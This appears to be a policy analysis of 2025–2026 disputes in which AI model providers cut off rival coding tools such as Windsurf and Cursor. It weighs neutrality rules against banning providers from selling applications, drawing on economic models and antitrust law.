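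OpenAI never completed the purchase. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes the collapse partly to Microsoft, whose agreement with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's intellectual property. On July 11 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and several colleagues. It paid about $2.4 billion for the staff and a license to the technology, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025), but took no stake in the company. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf became Devin Desktop on June 2, 2026, according to Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ*.

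Ramzanali and Rajan argue that Anthropic had a second reason to act, because it wanted to sell Claude Code to the same programmers. Brookings suggests that this may have been the more important reason. The sequence of events is evidence against this. On July 16, two days after Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf, Windsurf's paying users regained access to Claude through Windsurf's own supply, in a newer version. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, but OpenAI was no longer going to own it. However, Windsurf had also lost its chief executive by then and was a less dangerous competitor, so the timing does not entirely rule out competition as Anthropic's main motive.

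### OpenAI, xAI and Cursor

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI was using Claude to test GPT-5 before releasing it.

In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, from using Claude through Cursor. xAI was an indirect customer, since Anthropic sold Claude to Cursor and Cursor sold its editor to xAI. But by May, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* notes, Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February.

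SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock, completing the purchase on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor would keep the existing models until the cutoff but would not receive OpenAI's next model, Astra.

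OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the editor now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Even under the original plan, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying for their own API access. Cursor also had about two and a half months to prepare, far more than Windsurf had, and its owner had models of its own.

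In all four disputes, the provider refused to supply a company that developed rival models, or a company that such a developer owned or was about to buy. This complicates the case for a line-of-business restriction. Even if a rule had stopped Anthropic from selling Claude Code, Anthropic would still have had a reason not to supply OpenAI. But the same rule would have stopped OpenAI from trying to buy Windsurf, and on Kaplan's account Anthropic would then have had little reason to cut Windsurf off. The rule might not have helped Cursor, because xAI had a small share of the model market and a restriction limited to dominant providers would probably have let xAI's parent company buy a code editor.

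### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models," without its approval. Read literally, the clause covers applications as well as models. Anthropic could invoke it against any company that uses Claude to make a coding assistant, and perhaps legal software. But Anthropic has supplied several coding companies, including Cursor, so it has not applied the clause to everyone it covers.

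Google's and OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Google forbids developers to use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services," and OpenAI forbids them to use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI." OpenAI's clause would bar a company from training a rival to GPT on ChatGPT's answers, but not from using GPT to run a rival to Codex. Brookings treats all three policies as permission to disconnect competing applications, but only Anthropic's can fairly be read that way.

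However, a narrow clause does not guarantee supply. OpenAI relied on a contract term that let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners, and did not accuse Cursor of building a competing model. European law offered Cursor no obvious protection either. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) points out that the European Union's cloud-switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider wants to stop serving them.

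### Hidden discrimination and the other explanations

These refusals were all public. A provider could do similar damage less visibly, for example by giving a competitor slower responses than it gives its own application. Ramzanali and Rajan raise this possibility, but neither they nor Brookings identify a model provider that has done it. Their closest example comes from cloud computing, the layer below models. The Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for the company's best chips to serve another customer, a model developer that was its partner.

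In the spring of 2026 many programmers complained that Claude had become worse. The Pragmatic Engineer considered whether Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just told developers that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold. The complaints are better evidence of a shortage than of discrimination, because they covered Claude Code, and a company trying to favor its own application would be unlikely to make it worse. No case of discrimination has been proven, but that is only mildly reassuring because, as Khan observed of earlier platforms, the victim may not be able to tell.

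Providers also fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This gives even a provider that sells no applications a reason to refuse rival model developers. Long relays an interview in which a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is "basically impossible." If so, a provider might reasonably decide that refusing a rival is safer than trying to police it. OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX weakens that argument, because OpenAI had said it left because it distrusted Musk's companies, but then accepted technical and contractual protections instead.

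Security precautions can also give model providers a commercial advantage. The Trump administration has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, approving customers one at a time, and Anthropic deliberately made its Fable model worse at cybersecurity tasks. Long notes that the companies do not have to accept the same limits in their own applications. A provider's own product can therefore use a better model than its competitors can buy.

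Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has also required approval for outside services that give users direct access to its models, including "routers," which pass each request to one of several models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. These are sensible requirements for companies reselling a powerful model. But routers also make it easier for customers to switch providers, and OpenAI now decides which routers can offer its models.

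## A ban on competing or a duty to treat customers alike (the debate of 2026)

By early 2026, the disputes over access had persuaded several writers that model providers needed regulating, but few of them wanted to keep providers out of applications. Most preferred a neutrality rule. Ramzanali and Rajan published the most detailed version in January, with a sample statute for Congress to adapt.

### The neutrality proposal

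The general rule follows the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. It would forbid a foundation model provider to make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in prices, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to new versions of a model. Providers could still charge more for a faster service if they offered it on the open market. The rule expressly covers customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with. For example, OpenAI could not favor Harvey over other legal software companies just because its startup fund has a stake in Harvey.

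The statute adds some specific prohibitions. A provider could not:

- bundle access to a model with a product that supplying the model does not require;
- favor its affiliates when computing capacity is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use nonpublic business information from a customer's application to compete with it;
- make access conditional on any of these practices.

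Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service and their rules for who gets priority. They could refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government sanctions and security lists.

Ramzanali and Rajan offer their text as a blueprint, and it needs work. They want providers to treat their own products and outside customers alike, but the text refers to "customers" that the provider owns or operates, and Claude Code is Anthropic's product, not its customer. The security exception says that nothing in the law requires a provider to guard against fraud and other malicious activity, when the aim was clearly to let providers do so. The law would also apply to anyone who offers a foundation model, however small, whereas the Ending Platform Monopolies Act covered only very large platforms. Read literally, the ban on bundles might stop Google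 from including Gemini in Gmail, which would be close to a line-of-business restriction.

The statute does not define "similarly situated," which is its hardest phrase to apply. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic could reply that a company OpenAI is about to buy is not in the same situation as other customers. It is also unclear whether OpenAI itself could demand access to Claude, since the exceptions do not mention distillation.

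### Who wants a ban

Brookings endorsed the neutrality rule in March 2026 and wrote that banning model developers from entering the application market "makes no sense" because they bring "unique skills and resources" to areas like coding. It did not elaborate. Under a ban, Claude Code's engineers could still build coding tools at a separate company, so the loss would be whatever they gain from working alongside the people who train the model.

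*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (May 2026), by Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler, took a similar position. They write that the fact that model companies build applications "is not the problem," and would instead forbid them to cut off or slow down customers for competing with them. But Ramzanali's 2025 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, puts structural separation first in its plan for federal cloud legislation. Narechania and Sitaraman had also combined separation for the cloud with neutrality for models.

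The clearest call for the full ban comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry's power. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists "preventing AI foundation model companies from participating in other markets related to AI" as one possible form of structural separation. Another is keeping cloud companies out of the model market. The Open Markets Institute recommends "vertical integration restrictions" across the stack, which could include the same ban, though it doesn't specifically mention one.

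Neither organization argues in detail for banning model providers from applications, but Khan's objections to relying on neutrality alone provide most of the argument for a ban. Windsurf, for example, had only days to replace its supply of Claude, and no regulator is likely to decide a complaint that quickly. Customers' requests also pass through the provider's systems, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the provider's product team had learned from them. Investors would have to trust that a neutrality rule would be enforced for the years a startup takes to pay off, whereas a ban would remove the competitor they feared.

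### When does a provider gain from discriminating?

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a single provider that sells API access to competing applications and also sells an application of its own. Users choose among the applications by price and quality. Quality depends partly on each developer's own work and partly on the service it gets from the model, such as speed and reliability. The provider sets the level of service for itself and for its rivals, and gives rivals worse service than its own application when:

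α × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service | 0.7 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own application | 1.43 |
| s_U | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Price a rival pays for API access | 0.3 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market using the API | 0.8 |
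| η | Percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1 percent | 0.5 or 1 |
| q | Quality of the service a rival receives, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 |

The example values are illustrative except for the margin, which the model's standard formula for consumer choice sets at 1/(1 − s_U), or about 1.43. The left side of the condition is the provider's gain in the application market, which totals 0.24, with 0.21 from improving its own application and 0.03 from making a rival's worse. The right side is the API revenue it puts at risk, because rivals that get poor service may leave or never start. When η, which measures how sensitive rivals are to poor service, is 0.5, the right side is 0.20 and the provider discriminates. Doubling η to 1 while holding the other values fixed raises the right side to 0.40, and the provider no longer discriminates.

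Separation sets m to zero, because the provider no longer earns anything from an application. The left side is then also zero, so the provider gains nothing by discriminating. A neutrality rule does not remove the incentive but caps the gap in quality. Besanson suggests allowing a small gap of 0.10 to 0.15, because a provider that can never favor its own products may invest less.

The size of the gap is the left side minus the right, divided by γ, which measures how steeply costs rise as service improves. The example with η at 0.5 is consistent only if γ is about 0.28. The provider then gives its own application service of 0.74 and its rivals 0.60. A neutrality rule with a tolerance of 0.10 would require it to narrow that gap, but it could do so by making its own product worse. Separation would raise the rivals' service only to about 0.65 if nothing else changed, because most of the gap came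 from the provider favoring its own application rather than harming rivals.

Besanson also applies the model to real companies, and estimates a gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Besanson gives no figure for coding, where Claude Code competes with Anthropic's customers, and only recommends monitoring it. These estimates deserve little weight, because Besanson chose several of the parameters by judgment and the formula does not reproduce the results. With Besanson's inputs for Google, the gap is at most about 0.12, whatever the market shares.

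The model also has only one provider, while the real market has three large ones. Besanson includes a rival's option of moving to another provider in η, so a competitive market would have a high η and less discrimination. Besanson calls separation a "last resort" because it would destroy economies of scope, the savings one company makes by running both businesses. But Besanson sets those savings to zero in the baseline calculations and never estimates welfare under separation, so the ranking does not come from the model.

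*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what integration can save. In the paper's model, an application company pays a developer for each use of a foundation model and also spends money adapting it to its product. In the numerical example, the fee is 2.5, half of the 5 that each unit of use brings in. If the two companies merge, the fee between them disappears and the application business invests more. The drawback is that when a competing developer enters in the second period, the merged company keeps using its own model even if the newcomer's is cheaper to adapt.

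Integration therefore raises profits, consumer surplus and overall welfare when experience with one model is valuable and hard to transfer to another, but can lower all three when it matters little. Xu and colleagues use coding assistants as an example of model-specific experience. But Windsurf let its users choose among more than 20 models, which suggests that adapting to a new one was not prohibitively difficult. The merged company also does less harm if it can still use a competitor's model, as SpaceX does by offering OpenAI's models in its code editor.

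Xu and colleagues caution that their results do not settle whether any particular merger or access rule is a good idea. Their model has only one application company, so the developer has no rival application to shut out. Besanson's model has many applications but only one developer. Comparing a ban with a neutrality rule properly would require a model with several developers and several applications.

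### What a ban would cost

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that regulators are trying to punish offenses before they happen. Model developers usually work with several large technology companies, which makes it harder for any one of those companies to shut out competitors. The partnerships also lower developers' cost of capital. Barnett adds that leaders in digital markets can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared.

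Barnett defends partnerships, however, not a model provider's right to compete with its customers. A bigger worry about a ban is how much revenue it could cost providers. According to figures Besanson collected in early 2026, ChatGPT brought in about 66 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic got about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and API customers and the rest from its Claude chatbot. Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year in February, and the whole company was earning an estimated $30 billion a year in March.

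A ban on all applications would therefore hurt OpenAI much more than Anthropic. OpenAI would keep some of ChatGPT's revenue, because an independent ChatGPT would have to pay for a model and OpenAI would be the obvious supplier. It would also receive the proceeds if it sold the business. But it would lose the profit on its largest product and a guaranteed customer for its models, which could make expensive training runs harder to finance. A ban limited to coding assistants and similar products would cost OpenAI far less.

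### Can customers simply switch?

Open-weight models are the strongest check on a provider that mistreats its customers, because developers can run them without the provider's permission. Some also come close to closed models in quality. Brookings noted in March 2026 that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was about as good at coding as American models, at a far lower price.

Even a slightly weaker model can put a coding company at a disadvantage if its competitors have the newest one, especially if one of those competitors is the supplier. Startups welcomed the Chinese models, but Brookings found that large companies' own developers made little use of them. A developer can also keep some control over a model after publishing its weights. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta required some large users of its Llama models to accept license agreements, whose terms could in theory treat customers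 differently.

Still, this is a better objection to a ban than to a neutrality rule. If customers can leave easily, a provider loses little by promising to treat them alike, but it could lose a whole business under a ban. The objection would be weaker if open-weight models fell further behind or if the three leading providers all began refusing to serve their competitors.

### Can anyone police neutrality?

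Besanson proposes that an auditor send identical requests through the provider's own product and its API on the same day, then compare speed and error rates. The auditor would repeat this for months, in different regions and at different price levels, to distinguish a temporary shortage from lasting discrimination.

This should catch a provider that simply slows down its competitors. Subtler advantages are harder to judge, because a provider's own product comes with its own instructions, stored data and tools, some of which are legitimate features. The tolerance in Besanson's rule partly allows for such measurement problems, so a provider could discriminate a little without breaking it. Anthropic's engineers can also design Claude Code around an unreleased model. A strict duty to give everyone the same versions might force Anthropic to share every prototype or keep prototypes from its own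 application team.

Under a ban, a regulator would not have to compare how a provider treats its customers with how it treats its own product, but would have to decide when a chatbot counts as an application. As with the cloud, a ban would probably also need a neutrality rule to prevent the provider from discriminating among outside customers.

### Safety as a reason to refuse

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Besanson estimates that it was 25 to 40 percent ahead of Anthropic's best generally available model on cybersecurity tests. In Besanson's model, a provider gains more from restricting an AI system when the system is further ahead and the provider excludes more customers. But a public release could have helped criminals, so the same restriction can protect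 the public and hurt competitors.

Besanson would presume such a restriction legitimate if the provider published its reasons in advance, included everyone with a comparable need and set out the conditions for a wider release. Besanson judges that Glasswing met this standard because Anthropic had explained its purpose, admitted Google and Microsoft and committed to a broader release. Anthropic's release in June of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, is evidence of good faith. But admitting two large competitors to a group of a dozen does not show that Anthropic included every security company with a comparable need.

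The sample statute handles this situation poorly. Its exceptions mention malicious activity and security incidents, but not withholding a powerful model from law-abiding customers, so Anthropic would have to argue that its choice of partners was reasonable. Safety restrictions would be easier to trust under a ban because the provider would have no application of its own to favor, though it could still favor companies it had invested in.

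### The law in December 2026

A company that loses access to a model has little chance of winning in an American court, because antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The best precedent for a plaintiff is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case near the outer limit of liability. A plaintiff would also have to prove monopoly power, which is hard when the leading provider receives about 40 percent of API spending.

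The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would make some of these cases easier, but Brookings thought in March that Congress was unlikely to pass it. Ramzanali and Rajan expect the act to cover AI models once the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department jointly designate a company's service. They also suggest that the FTC could write a neutrality rule under its existing power over unfair methods of competition, though they expect a lawsuit. A lawsuit would be a serious risk, because in 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on noncompete agreements, holding that the agency lacked authority to issue it.

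States could act on their own, as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law, which a federal appeals court allowed to stand in 2022. But Congress may prevent them from doing so. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. Whether it would override a state neutrality rule depends on the final wording.

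The European Union already has a suitable law, the Digital Markets Act, which bars designated large platforms from favoring their own products or discriminating over access. But Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend the act to generative AI services. Some critics would welcome that decision. In a white paper, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) warns against mechanically applying to AI assistants and agents the same approach that regulators took to the big technology platforms.

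No pending bill or lawsuit appears to seek a ban on model providers selling applications. In its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, but in March 2025 it asked only for advance notice of new ones. The closest proposal in Congress comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, who also introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act in 2021. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) describes her plan to separate AI infrastructure from AI systems, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banking from investment banking. The plan would also require federal charters and safety testing. If "infrastructure" means cloud computing and "systems" means models and the products built on them, the split would divide Google and Microsoft but let Anthropic keep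 selling both Claude and Claude Code.
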